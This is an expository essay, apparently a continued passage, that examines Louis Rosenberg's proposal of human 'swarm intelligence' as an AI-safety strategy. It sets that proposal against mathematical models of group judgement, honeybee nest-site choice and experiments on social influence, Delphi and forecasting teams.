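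Weyl said of the race between East and West that if two drivers are racing towards a wall, the winner is the one who swerves. Governments that wanted to leave the race would have to agree on limits and trust each other to observe them. Swarms could help with this if they made it easier for large groups to reach agreement. In this role, though, a swarm would be a diplomatic tool, and its members would not need to be superintelligent.

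Speed is a problem for any swarm meant to supervise machines. Rosenberg's first essay describes 52 people who took 22 seconds to predict a presidential nominee. Conversational swarms have needed several minutes. Software can take thousands of actions in that time, and people need additional time to notice that a decision is needed and gather to discuss it.

Grace's notes contain a partial answer. A shop employee can react at once when somebody tries to steal chewing gum, because the company hired and trained its staff months earlier. A swarm could similarly decide in advance what an AI system may do, then let the system act within those rules. For example, a hospital might use a swarm to decide when software may change a patient's dose without asking a doctor. This would be fast enough for many decisions. But safety would then depend on whether the system follows the rules in situations nobody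 foresaw, which is the alignment problem Rosenberg hoped to avoid.

If managers defer to AI agents because the agents seem cleverer, members of a swarm in the 2025 version may defer to the agent in their room for the same reason. Rosenberg gives each room its own agent, which should help against an isolated mistake. It would help less if all the agents ran on the same language model and made the same mistake. Rosenberg calls for more research on how to protect human agency in these groups.

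Managers would also need a reason to gather a hundred employees when an agent could answer in seconds. Accuracy may stop being a reason as AI models improve. In the VentureBeat essay, Rosenberg reported that the average of 240 people's guesses was far better than ChatGPT's guess, but added "for now". A more lasting reason is that people should have a say in decisions about what matters to them, even when a machine could predict the consequences better. This would justify human deliberation even if the group were not superintelligent. But a company in a hurry might ignore it, so widespread use of swarms would probably depend on laws or professional rules that require people to decide.

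### Reception among AI safety researchers

No AI safety researcher or organisation outside Unanimous AI appears to have adopted artificial swarm intelligence as a safety strategy. Several have written about related ideas, but without using Rosenberg's platforms or endorsing his argument.

AI Impacts treats human institutions mainly as evidence. It asks whether people's successes and failures in controlling organisations more capable than any individual could teach us about controlling AI. It also asks whether the methods that work do so only by making the organisation less capable. Rosenberg's second premise assumes that they don't, because it requires a group to stay humane as it becomes more intelligent.

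*The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a superintelligence made from copies of people. Its creator would scan the brains of some capable, cooperative friends and run billions of copies at a hundred times normal speed. The collective would avoid the slowness of human discussion, and its values would come from people its creator had reason to trust. But it would require whole-brain emulation, which does not exist, and the paper presents it only as a possibility.

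The most similar work is *United We Align*, a research agenda that proposes six lines of experiment on collective human intelligence. Like the 2015 argument, it suggests that better groups could gain time, but for alignment researchers to find solutions. Better groups would help with that research, not replace it.

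## What theory predicts about feedback in groups

Rosenberg's case for swarms depends on people deciding better when they can react to one another, a claim that mathematics alone cannot settle. Feedback lets a group use what its best-informed members know, but it also spreads mistakes. A few simple models show when each effect should be larger.

### What a group gains from disagreement

As the guesses about Galton's ox showed, a mean never misses by more than its members do on average. The diversity prediction theorem, which the social scientist Scott Page named, gives the exact size of the advantage when errors are squared:

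(mean guess − truth)² = average of (each guess − truth)² − variance of the guesses

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean. The theorem is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any set of numbers.

Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The mean guess is 105, and the variance of the guesses is 350. Subtracting 350 from 375 leaves 25, which is the squared error of the mean guess.

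Now suppose all three see the mean and move halfway towards it, to 92.5, 107.5 and 115. Each is now closer to the truth, and their average squared error has fallen from 375 to 112.5. But the mean is still 105. A researcher who measured only the members' accuracy would report a large improvement, although the group's answer had not changed.

If instead the person who said 125 is forceful, the other two might move two-thirds of the way towards 125. The guesses become 110, 120 and 125. The average squared error is still 375, but the variance drops to about 39 and the group's mean misses by about 18 instead of 5. Even following the most accurate member would have done some harm. If the others had moved two-thirds of the way towards 110, the mean would have been about 108, because the low guess would have offset the high one less.

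### What correlated errors cost

To predict how a group will do before anyone has guessed, one can treat the guesses as random. Say that each person's error has standard deviation σ and that any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the mean of n guesses is then:

σ²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

Adding members shrinks the 1/n term, which comes from errors peculiar to each person, but does not remove the term with ρ, which comes from pairs of people erring in the same direction.

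With 25 people and σ = 10, the standard error of the mean is 2.0 if the errors are independent. If the correlation between errors is ρ = 0.3, the standard error is about 5.7, so the mean of 25 people is about as accurate as the mean of three independent people. With a thousand people and the same correlation, the standard error would still be 5.5.

People who follow the same news make correlated errors even when no software connects them, so surveys can have this problem too. Feedback can make the errors more correlated. It therefore improves group judgement only if it reduces an error the whole group shares, or shifts weight to better-informed members, by enough to outweigh the loss of independence.

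For example, suppose 25 people answer separately, their errors are independent with σ = 10, and they guess 6 too high on average. The expected squared error of their mean is 6² for the bias plus 4 for the variance, or 40. If feedback raises ρ to 0.3 and leaves σ unchanged, the variance rises to 32.8. The expected squared error then stays at 40 only if feedback also cuts the bias from 6 to about 2.7.

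Rising correlation does not always make the group's mean less accurate, however, because feedback usually changes σ as well. If all 25 people move halfway towards the group's mean, ρ rises from 0 to about 0.11, but σ falls from 10 to 5.3, so the standard error of the mean stays at 2.0. Greater similarity among the members' answers therefore does not by itself show whether a swarm has lost accuracy.

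### Juries and cascades

The classic result for yes-or-no questions is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If jurors vote independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. Votes are independent if, once the true answer is fixed, knowing one juror's vote doesn't help predict whether another will vote correctly.

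If 25 jurors vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If they instead form five blocks of five, and everyone in a block copies its leader, the jury is only as accurate as five independent voters, about 68%. The theorem also works in reverse, so if a question is misleading and each juror has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 25 is right about 15% of the time. Discussion could help here, because a juror who sees the trick can explain it to the rest. *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making* (List, Elsholtz and Seeley, 2008) argues that communication can either strengthen or undermine Condorcet's effect.

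The best-known way for feedback to go wrong is an information cascade. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described cascades in 1992, and Banerjee published a similar model of herding the same year. In Banerjee's example, 100 people choose between two neighbouring restaurants. Restaurant A has a slightly better reputation, but 99 of the 100 have a private tip that B is better. The one person with a tip for A happens to choose first. The second person sees this, reasons that the two tips cancel out, falls back on reputation and also chooses A. Her choice reveals nothing about her tip, so the third person is in the same position, and all 100 end up in A even though nobody has reasoned badly.

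In a simple version of the model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people take turns choosing between two options, each with a private hint that is right 60% of the time. Anyone who sees a tie follows their own hint. Once one option leads by two, a single contrary hint cannot outweigh the lead, so everyone after that follows the crowd. The chance that the crowd settles on the right option is 0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²), or about 69%, however many people join. A majority vote of 25 people choosing separately would be right much more often.

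This is the herding that Rosenberg objects to in markets. Members of a swarm act at the same time, which should help. If 25 people pull equally hard before any of them can react, the puck's first movement reflects 25 hints instead of one or two. If everyone then pulls the same way, the group is right 85% of the time, the same as in a vote, so feedback has neither helped nor harmed.

Some of the danger of herding returns if members start at different speeds. If five quick members set the direction and the rest follow, the group's accuracy falls back to 68%. Unlike Banerjee's diners, members can still change their minds before the puck arrives, but the puck's movement gives them no reason to.

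### Influential members

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model in 1974 that suits a group revising its views repeatedly. In every round, each person replaces their estimate with a weighted average of everyone's current estimates, including their own:

new estimate of person i = sum over all j of w(i, j) × current estimate of person j

The weight w(i, j) is how much person i trusts person j, and each person's weights add up to 1. If everyone influences everyone else at least indirectly, and people keep some trust in themselves, the group converges on a single weighted average of the opening estimates. A person's weight in that average depends on how much others trust them and how influential those others are.

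Suppose that, of the three people who guessed 80, 110 and 125, the first two each put 50% weight on their own view and 50% on the third person's. The third puts 80% on their own view and 10% on each of the others'. The third person ends up with five-sevenths of the influence, and the group agrees on about 116, which is worse than its original average of 105.

Concentrated influence can also help when it falls on an expert. In a group of 25 whose errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10, giving one ordinary member 40% of the final weight and sharing the rest equally raises the standard error of the group's estimate from 2.0 to 4.2. If that member is an expert with a standard deviation of only 2, the standard error instead falls to about 1.5. But Golub and Jackson proved in 2010 that, as a DeGroot group with unbiased, independent opening estimates grows, it converges on the truth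 only if the weight of its most influential member shrinks towards zero.

A member who trusts nobody else will eventually bring a DeGroot group to their own opening view, provided that everyone else gives them some weight, directly or indirectly. A graphical swarm ends long before that, but a member who keeps pulling the same way while others compromise still gains influence. The weights that Unanimous AI's algorithm assigns depend partly on whether members stay consistent. If consistency raises a member's weight, the algorithm will favour stubborn people as well as experts who have good reason to hold firm.

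### When to trust confidence

Giving more weight to confident people works only if they are more often right. For independent voters on a yes-or-no question, the best weight for someone who is right with probability *p* is the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). This is about 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one person at 90% should outvote five at 60%.

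Suppose five members of a six-person group are each right 60% of the time, and the software decides from how hard the sixth pulls that this member is right 90% of the time. The group then follows the sixth member every time. If the software is correct, the group is right 90% of the time. If the sixth member is no better than the others, the group is right only 60% of the time, while the other five would have been right 68% of the time by voting without that member.

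Confidence is a good guide to accuracy when people can tell what they know from what they are guessing. Weather forecasters learn how far to trust themselves because they find out every day whether they were right. Someone who has counted the sweets in a jar has good reason to be surer than someone who glanced at it.

Confidence misleads when a wrong answer feels obvious. Many people believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania because it is the state's most famous city, and they may be just as sure as those who know that the capital is Harrisburg. The psychologist Asher Koriat has argued that confidence tracks what most people think more closely than it tracks the truth. If so, weighting by confidence helps when the majority is right and hurts when the majority is wrong.

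Another problem with a swarm is that members may become more confident when they see the puck moving their way. If they then pull harder, the extra pull reflects agreement that the software has already measured. Confidence recorded before anyone sees the puck would be a better measure.

### How bees combine independence with influence

Honeybees choosing a nest influence each other strongly, yet usually pick the best site. American Scientist's *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (2006) describes how Thomas Seeley and his colleagues worked out why. In one swarm they filmed, the scouts danced for about 16 hours over three days, advertising 11 sites before settling on one.

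A scout dances longer for a better site, and she makes each dance about 15 circuits shorter than her last. A scout whose first dance has 90 circuits performs 315 in all, while one who starts at 30 performs only 45, so a threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in total dancing. An uncommitted bee who follows a dance flies to the site and inspects it before deciding whether to dance for it. The swarm starts preparing to leave once 15 or so bees are at one site together, which means that about 150 are visiting it. Seeley's team confirmed that bees respond to this quorum. When the team put five good boxes side by side, which spread the visitors out, the swarms took 442 minutes on average to leave, compared with 196 with a single box.

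List and colleagues built a simulation to separate two kinds of influence. It had 200 scout bees and five sites with qualities of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10. One setting controlled how strongly dances influenced which sites bees visited, and another controlled how often bees copied a dance without judging the site. To win, a site needed more than twice the support of its nearest rival, and over 20% of the scouts had to be dancing. When dances strongly influenced visits but every bee judged sites for herself, the best site won 98% of 250 runs. When dances had a weak influence, it won only 4%, mostly because no site got far enough ahead. Under a looser rule, which required only more support than any other site, the best site won 100% of runs with strong influence and 70% with weak influence. When bees copied dances without judging the sites, they still reached a consensus, but the site they chose depended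 on chance, and in one run they quickly settled on the second-worst.

These results come from a model, but a simplified version of it in *Independence and interdependence in the nest-site choice by honeybee swarms* behaves in largely the same way. The results also suggest how people might organise decisions. *Independence and interdependence: lessons from the hive* argues that many human institutions need interdependence when they decide which options to consider, and independence when they choose among them.

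In a graphical swarm, the organiser usually fixes the options in advance and members influence each other while choosing, which is nearly the reverse of what bees do. Conversational swarms are more like bees in that surrogate agents carry new suggestions from room to room, but members also hear which suggestions are popular before they have made up their minds. Letting people talk first and then vote in private would be closer to what bees do.

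### Stop signals

Scouts also discourage each other. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2011), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, studied a signal in which one bee butts another with her head and vibrates briefly. A dancer who receives several of these signals is likely to stop dancing. The researchers offered two swarms a pair of identical boxes and marked the scouts with paint according to which box they had visited. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from visitors to the other box and 24 from visitors to their own.

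One can write the process as an equation. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of scouts committed to two sites, and *u* the share committed to neither. Then:

rate of change of *a* = *du* + *rua* − *ka* − *sab*

Scouts discover the site on their own at rate *d*, recruit others to it at rate *r* and lose interest at rate *k*. The last term is the effect of stop signals from the other site's scouts, with strength *s*. Swapping *a* and *b* gives the equation for the other site.

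*A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* (Pais, Hogan and colleagues, 2013) analyses a version in which a site of value *v* has discovery and recruitment rates of *v* and an abandonment rate of 1/*v*. With two equal sites, weak stop signals leave the swarm evenly divided. Once their strength, *s*, exceeds 4*v*³ ÷ (*v*² − 1)², the swarm picks one site at random. That threshold is about 3.6 when *v* is 2 and 0.87 when *v* is 5. A swarm with *s* = 2 would therefore choose quickly between two good sites but stay undecided between two poor ones, which gives its scouts time to find a better site. However, very strong stop signals can let a swarm settle on the worse of two unequal sites.

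Opposing pulls on a puck have some of the same effect, but a graphical swarm gains nothing by holding out for a better answer, because nobody can find one during the session.

### Are swarms like brains?

Rosenberg also compares swarms with brains. When a monkey judges which way dots on a screen are moving, groups of neurons gather evidence for each direction until one group reaches a threshold. The drift-diffusion model describes this as a running total of the evidence for one option minus the evidence for the other. Under certain conditions, stopping when the total reaches a fixed level gives the fastest possible decisions for a given error rate.

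Marshall, Bogacz and colleagues concluded in *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies* (2009) that insect colonies may be able to make statistically optimal decisions through direct competition between groups of scouts. In their model, scouts convert each other directly from one site to the other. But Seeley and colleagues showed that this leaves a swarm deadlocked between equal sites if commitment decays even slightly, and that their own stop-signal model avoids the problem. Pais and colleagues later found that the stop-signal model was not statistically optimal under the settings they studied. So bees decide well, and in a way that resembles a brain, but optimality was proved for a different mechanism from the one Seeley's team observed.

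A graphical swarm looks even more like the drift-diffusion model than a bee swarm does, because the puck's position is a kind of running total. But the model is accurate because new evidence keeps arriving, as when a monkey who watches the dots for four times as long sees four times as much. People who keep pulling a puck add no new information unless they have thought of something in the meantime, so the puck can travel a long way on very little information. According to UKRI's *Optimal Collective Decision-Making in Social Insects*, a description of a British research project, colonies differ from some models of the brain because they must actively go out and sample their options. Members of a graphical swarm usually don't do this during a session.

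### What people at a puck do differently

The most important difference is that each scout inspects the site itself, and so adds a fresh, if imperfect, judgement. People predicting an election may all rely on the same two polls, in which case many of their pulls repeat the same evidence. The analogy works better for radiologists, who each look at the X-ray themselves, although they all see the same image and may miss the same faint shadow.

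Bees' support for a site also fades, so a site stays popular only if new visitors keep approving of it. In the American Scientist model, when scouts shortened their dances more slowly than real bees do, swarms often reached a quorum at several sites at once and failed to decide. By contrast, a person can pull at full strength until the end of a session without reconsidering.

Finally, a bee on the swarm cannot see a running total. Seeley's team saw no sign that scouts poll the other dancers. A bee follows a dance, flies off and may take some time to return, by which point she has information of her own. In contrast, everyone moving a puck sees the net result continuously and can react within a second. This makes agreement much faster, but it leaves people little chance to form an opinion before they know the group's.

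People have advantages over bees too. A person can compare all the answers on the screen, whereas most scouts visit only one site, as *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* notes. People can also give reasons, while a bee can report how good a site seemed but can't explain that another scout overlooked a crack in the wall. Conversational swarms depend on this ability to give reasons, which graphical swarms don't use.

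Rosenberg compares conversational swarms to schools of fish rather than swarms of bees. A fish senses its neighbours' movements through an organ called the lateral line, and because neighbourhoods overlap, a change of direction can spread through the whole school. He imagines three predators approaching from different sides, each visible to only a few fish. Averaging the judgements of all the fish would be useless, because most of them know nothing about any of the predators. The example is hypothetical, but it illustrates why communication should help most when group members know different things. A group whose members are all looking at the same photograph of a jar usually has less to gain from communicating.

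Fish in a school respond mainly to their neighbours, but a conversational swarm can link all its rooms at once. Rosenberg calls this a "hyperswarm" and considers it significantly more efficient than the biology that inspired it. Linking every room probably does spread ideas faster, but it could reduce accuracy if a popular idea reaches every room before any of them has developed an alternative. In the simulation by List and colleagues, scout bees that visited only the sites others advertised could not discover new ones. Researchers could test for a similar effect on Thinkscape by giving groups the same question and varying how many rooms each surrogate agent can reach, and how soon.

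## Independent experiments on people who see each other's answers

In theory, feedback can help or harm a group's judgement, and researchers who don't sell a swarm product have tested which happens. They showed people numbers on a screen, votes on a website or messages in a chatroom instead of a puck. Their results are still relevant to swarms, because people using any of these methods learn what others think before giving a final answer.

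This research covers both social feedback, which shows people what others think, and performance feedback, which shows them who has been right. A swarm can give only social feedback during a session, since nobody yet knows the answer. Groups often do well with performance feedback, but a swarm's developer can't cite those results as support.

### Estimates that narrow without improving

Critics of group discussion most often cite an experiment from ETH Zurich. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues seated 144 students in separate cubicles, 12 to a session, and asked them six questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy and the number of murders in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for answers within 40% of the truth. Between rounds, the students saw no information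 about the group's answers to two of the questions, the group's mean answer to another two, and a chart of everyone's earlier answers to the remaining two.

Either kind of feedback moved the estimates closer together but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's average. Students who saw feedback also became more confident than those who saw none, and the truth ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. The researchers measured this last effect by counting how far they could move inward from both ends of the sorted list of 12 estimates with the truth still in between. Feedback lowered this score by about one, out of a maximum of six.

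The word "undermine" in the title suggests more harm than the researchers found. They report in a footnote that the error of the group's average fell slightly. The students' guesses had also moved closer together, so by the diversity prediction theorem their individual errors must have fallen on average. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, reports that a reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this. He also argues that the experiment was too small to detect the improvement in the group's answer that his model predicts.

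Other researchers have found the same gain for individuals. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron were surprised by the Zurich result, and participants in their own study, *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), became more accurate. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes an online game for groups of six. The median player's error on a 100-point scale fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after one look at the others' answers, and to 9.8 after a second.

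The Zurich students were also reacting to the mean guess, which was a poor summary of the group's opinion. When they estimated Switzerland's population density, the median first guess was 130 inhabitants per square kilometre and the correct answer was 184, but a few enormous guesses raised the mean to 2,644. Some students typed absurd numbers on purpose, apparently to see how far they could move the mean, and the researchers removed these "fun moves" from the data. The inflated mean helped here, because most students had guessed too low and it pulled their guesses upwards. On questions where people tend to guess too high, it would have pulled them further from the truth. Extreme inputs distort a puck's movement less, since each magnet has a maximum pull.

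The rise in confidence is more worrying for swarms. A group that has converged feels and looks more confident, whether or not it has learned anything. The narrower range does no harm to someone who receives only the final answer, but anyone who takes close agreement as a sign of reliability will trust the group too much.

How much harm convergence does depends on the group's initial accuracy and diversity. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) presents a mathematical model that reproduces the results of an earlier experiment, and concludes that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether social influence is good or bad in general. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes a harmful case, in which most people start with the same bias, move towards the most common answers and agree on something false.

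### When early opinions count for most

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, measured how a single early vote affected later ones on a news website whose readers vote on each other's comments. Over five months and about 101,000 comments, they randomly gave some comments one upvote and others one downvote as soon as they were posted. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote a comment that had received the artificial upvote, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Readers tended to correct the artificial downvotes, so those had no lasting effect.

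Because the researchers chose the comments at random, the difference can't be due to quality. But a comment has no correct rating, so the experiment shows that early votes distort a group's opinion without showing that they make it factually wrong. Frey and van de Rijt (2021) tested the effect on accuracy in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*. People chose among answers one after another and, as the theory of cascades predicts, groups whose members could see earlier choices were less reliable than groups whose members chose alone.

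*A normative theory of luck* suggests that people may follow a visible majority because they believe others know more or because they feel uncomfortable differing from it. In both cases, the popular choice can move away from what people privately believe. When social influence is strong, the most popular option can be worse than less popular ones.

Members of a graphical swarm all start at once, but a few quick ones can still set the direction. Researchers could measure this effect by copying the method of Muchnik and colleagues. They would secretly nudge the puck towards a random answer in the first second of each session, then record how often the group finishes there.

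### Networks with and without a centre

The best evidence that social feedback can improve a group's answer comes from Becker, Brackbill and Centola's *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). They asked 1,360 people recruited online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal, the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone answered three times, with a minute each time, and was paid more for closer estimates.

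The researchers ran 13 trials, each with two networks of 40 people. In the decentralised network, each person was connected to four others and saw the average of their answers between rounds. In the centralised network, one person was connected to all the rest, who saw only that person's answer. Another eight groups of 40 revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

In the decentralised networks, the spread of answers fell by 43%, much as in Zurich, but this time the group's estimate became more accurate. The error of the mean fell by 10%, from 0.69 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first guesses, and the error of the median fell by 12%. Becker and colleagues report in an appendix that the error of the mean fell in 12 of the 13 trials. Individual error fell by 23% on average. Among people who revised alone, it fell by only 3%, and the mean and the median did not change significantly,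 so having second and third attempts does not explain the gain.

The mean improved because the people who were more accurate at the start changed their answers less. Suppose the true value is 100, and two people guess 100 and 140. If each moves halfway towards the other, both end at 120 and the mean does not change. If the first moves a quarter of the way and the second three-quarters, both end at 110, and the error of the mean falls from 20 to 10.

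Inaccurate people might move further simply because they start further from everyone else. Becker therefore compared people who began equally far from their neighbours' average. The correlation between initial error and the size of the revision was still 0.25, down from 0.41. Groups in which this correlation was stronger also improved more. People who hold firm are somewhat more likely to be right, which gives some support to Unanimous AI's practice of taking members' consistency into account. But a correlation of 0.25 is too weak to distinguish them reliably from people who are merely stubborn.

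Whether the centralised networks improved depended on the person in the middle. When that person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the mean fell by 43%, and when it pulled the group away, the error rose by 19%. The central person could help even with a guess that was further off than the group's mean. If the truth is 100 and the mean is 90, a central guess of 120 will at first pull the mean closer to the truth.

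Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. The first guesses also matter, as the title *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* states, and data from Becker and colleagues show how this can happen. People in a decentralised network tend to converge on the mean of their first guesses, so the median improves if the mean lies in the direction of the truth. This was true of 21 of the 24 sets of guesses on questions about counts, such as the number of sweets in a jar, because people tend to guess low while a few large guesses raise the mean. On questions about percentages it was true of only 18 of 35, about what chance would produce. Testing feedback only on questions like the one about sweets would therefore make it look more dependable than it is.

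The improvement is also small in practice. If a group's mean was off by 100 sweets, a 10% reduction in error would leave it off by 90.

### Averaging the results of small debates

Discussion seems to help more than seeing other people's numbers. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, questioned an audience of 5,180 at a public event. Everyone had 20 seconds to answer each of eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, they answered all eight again alone.

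The main analysis covers the 280 groups in which all five members gave valid answers. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first guesses. When people answered again alone, the error of their average fell by less than 3% on questions they had not discussed and by much more on questions they had discussed, so a second chance to think can't explain the difference.

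However, a single group's agreed answer was not significantly better than the average of its five members' first guesses. The advantage appeared only when the researchers averaged the answers of three or more groups. They found that discussion reduced the bias people shared but pushed the groups' answers further apart. Averaging removes the error from that spread, but it can't remove a shared bias.

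Suppose people guess 10 too low on average, so the mean of 1,400 guesses also misses by about 10. If discussion reduces the bias to 4, but different groups' answers vary with a standard deviation of 8, one group will typically miss by about 9 (the square root of 4² + 8²), which is only slightly better. The average of four groups will typically miss by less than 6.

This matters for swarms because a session normally produces one answer from one group. Someone with 100 people might do better to run four separate swarms of 25 and average the results than to run one swarm of 100. Conversational swarms divide people into small rooms but pass arguments between the rooms while people are still talking. The groups in the audience never communicated with each other, so their success doesn't show whether connecting them would have helped.

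Navajas and colleagues compared the answers that groups agreed on after a minute of discussion with the results of seven simple rules for combining the members' first guesses. These rules included taking the median, giving confident people more weight and giving more weight to people who resisted influence. The groups were more accurate than every rule. In a second experiment, 100 people rated how their groups had reached agreement. They gave "we shared arguments and reasoned together" an average of 7.7 out of 10, and gave the lowest rating to following whoever was least willing to change their mind. People may describe their own reasoning too favourably, so transcripts would be better evidence.

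In *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (2025), Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues put 500 people into 125 chatrooms of four, gave them up to five minutes per question and collected the transcripts. This time even a single group did better than its members' average, with 39% less error. Trained readers then scored each conversation on two strategies. Members could share their guesses and combine them, or they could break the problem into parts and calculate a new answer, for example by treating the Eiffel Tower as a building of 100 storeys, each 3.5 metres high. Groups that calculated tended to make smaller errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.20).

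To test whether the strategy caused the improvement, the researchers randomly assigned 60 new groups to use one strategy or the other. Those told to calculate did better, although the difference was small and only just significant (p = 0.04). In a third study, 80 people applied the calculating method in groups of four and another 80 applied it alone in an empty chatroom, with the same time limit. Both improved, but those in groups improved more. With only 20 groups, the size of that advantage is uncertain. The comparison is still valuable because people working alone had the same method and comparable time, which is often not the case when swarms are compared with surveys.

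Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues name three other replications of the original result, from 2021, 2022 and 2024, including one on forecasts and one on the fact-checking of politicians. But two share an author with the 2017 paper, and Niccolò Pescetelli, who led the third, had earlier written *Crowds vs Swarms* with Rosenberg. The finding has held up across different tasks, but a laboratory with no connection to either group should test it. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) reports the same pattern among AI models, which gained more from discussing their answers than from only seeing each other's.

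### Networks that learn who was right

In *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, Almaatouq and colleagues (2020) asked people to estimate, over many rounds, how strongly two quantities in a scatter plot were correlated. In some groups, members always saw the same people's answers. In others, they could choose whom to follow, and some of these groups also learned how accurate everyone had been. When members could choose and also knew everyone's accuracy, they began following those who were doing well, and the group's estimates became more accurate than those of its best member.

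This would meet Rosenberg's standard for collective superintelligence, at least on scatter plots. But the groups relied on information that a swarm doesn't provide. The researchers gave some people harder versions of the task than others and changed the difficulty partway through. The groups adapted because members could see whose answers had stopped being good, which they would have had to guess from social feedback alone.

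People use such information sensibly when they have it. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes an experiment in which participants exchanged signals about whether to evacuate and could change their connections after each round. They formed a link 77.8% of the time when the other person had acted correctly, and 50.6% of the time when that person had not. They also broke links about twice as often with people who had been wrong as with people who had been right. Individual behaviour stayed the same, but true signals spread better because the network had changed.

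A swarm could do something similar if the same people met repeatedly. A company that runs a weekly sales forecast could show members their past scores, or give more weight to those with better records. In its published description of its weighting, Unanimous AI mentions behaviour during the session, such as consistency and conviction, but not past accuracy. Conviction is available immediately, even on a one-off question, while a record takes months to build, but for repeated forecasts the record is probably the better guide.

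### Delphi, markets and forecasting teams

Research on structured methods has tested whether organising people's feedback gives better results than a survey. Rowe and Wright reviewed studies of one such method, Delphi, in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than an average of independent answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods.

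This count treats large and tiny differences alike, and researchers may have left some failures unpublished. But 12 to two is a good record against a comparison method that most swarm studies also use. It suggests that any feedback, however slow, may bring much of the gain that a swarm's developer attributes to real-time feedback. Gürçay and colleagues cite a later study by Rowe, Wright and McColl, who found that people became more accurate when they received feedback containing either statistics or arguments than when they received none.

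Graefe and Armstrong (2011) compared four methods in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on an estimation task*. In a nominal group, members write down their answers alone, discuss them, and then answer privately again. They divided 227 people into 11 groups per method and asked ten factual questions with percentages as answers. Overall, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the methods. Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of the members' earlier answers, but nominal groups and markets improved little on that average. The task gave people few unique facts to share, which may explain the small gains.

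Forecasting tournaments have tested feedback on harder questions and for much longer. From 2011, the Good Judgment Project, a university research team, competed in a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies, with thousands of volunteers forecasting world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) reported that volunteers randomly assigned to teams forecast more accurately than those assigned to work alone. Team members could share articles, explain their reasoning and question each other for weeks, and they received accuracy scores as events resolved. The result is good evidence that teams help, but weak evidence for swarms because it combines the effects of social feedback, reasons and performance feedback.

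Atanasov and colleagues (2017) used the same tournament to compare prediction markets with prediction polls, in which people submit probabilities, update them as news arrives and receive accuracy scores. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* covers 261 events and more than 2,400 people, who were randomly assigned to one method or the other. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But polls of teams were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the combined probabilities for being systematically too cautious or too bold.

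This result is a reason to be careful about claims that swarms beat surveys. The same sort of poll can lose to a market or beat it, depending on how one combines the answers. A swarm that beats a plain mean might therefore still lose to a weighted survey of the same people, which would be easier to run because nobody has to log in at the same time.

### What a graphical swarm has in common with the successes

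Anonymity is one advantage that a graphical swarm shares with Delphi. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, many people gave an obviously wrong answer after hearing everyone else in the room give it. Becker describes a follow-up in which Deutsch and Gerard (1955) compared people who could see each other with people who answered anonymously. Anonymous participants still conformed, but much less. Members of a swarm can't see whether the person pulling against them is their manager, so they should feel less pressure to agree for the sake of agreeing.

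Equal influence, which separated success from failure in the experiment by Becker and colleagues, is harder to judge. Skilful pulling and the company's proprietary weighting both make influence unequal in a graphical swarm, although the swarm looks decentralised because all members watch the same puck and nobody has a central position on the screen. If one member often had a large share of the influence, the group would behave more like a centralised network.

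In the experiments by Lorenz, Becker and Navajas, everyone wrote down an answer before seeing any others. A graphical swarm doesn't require this. Asking members to record a private answer first would take half a minute and give researchers an independent average of the same people's answers to compare with the swarm's.

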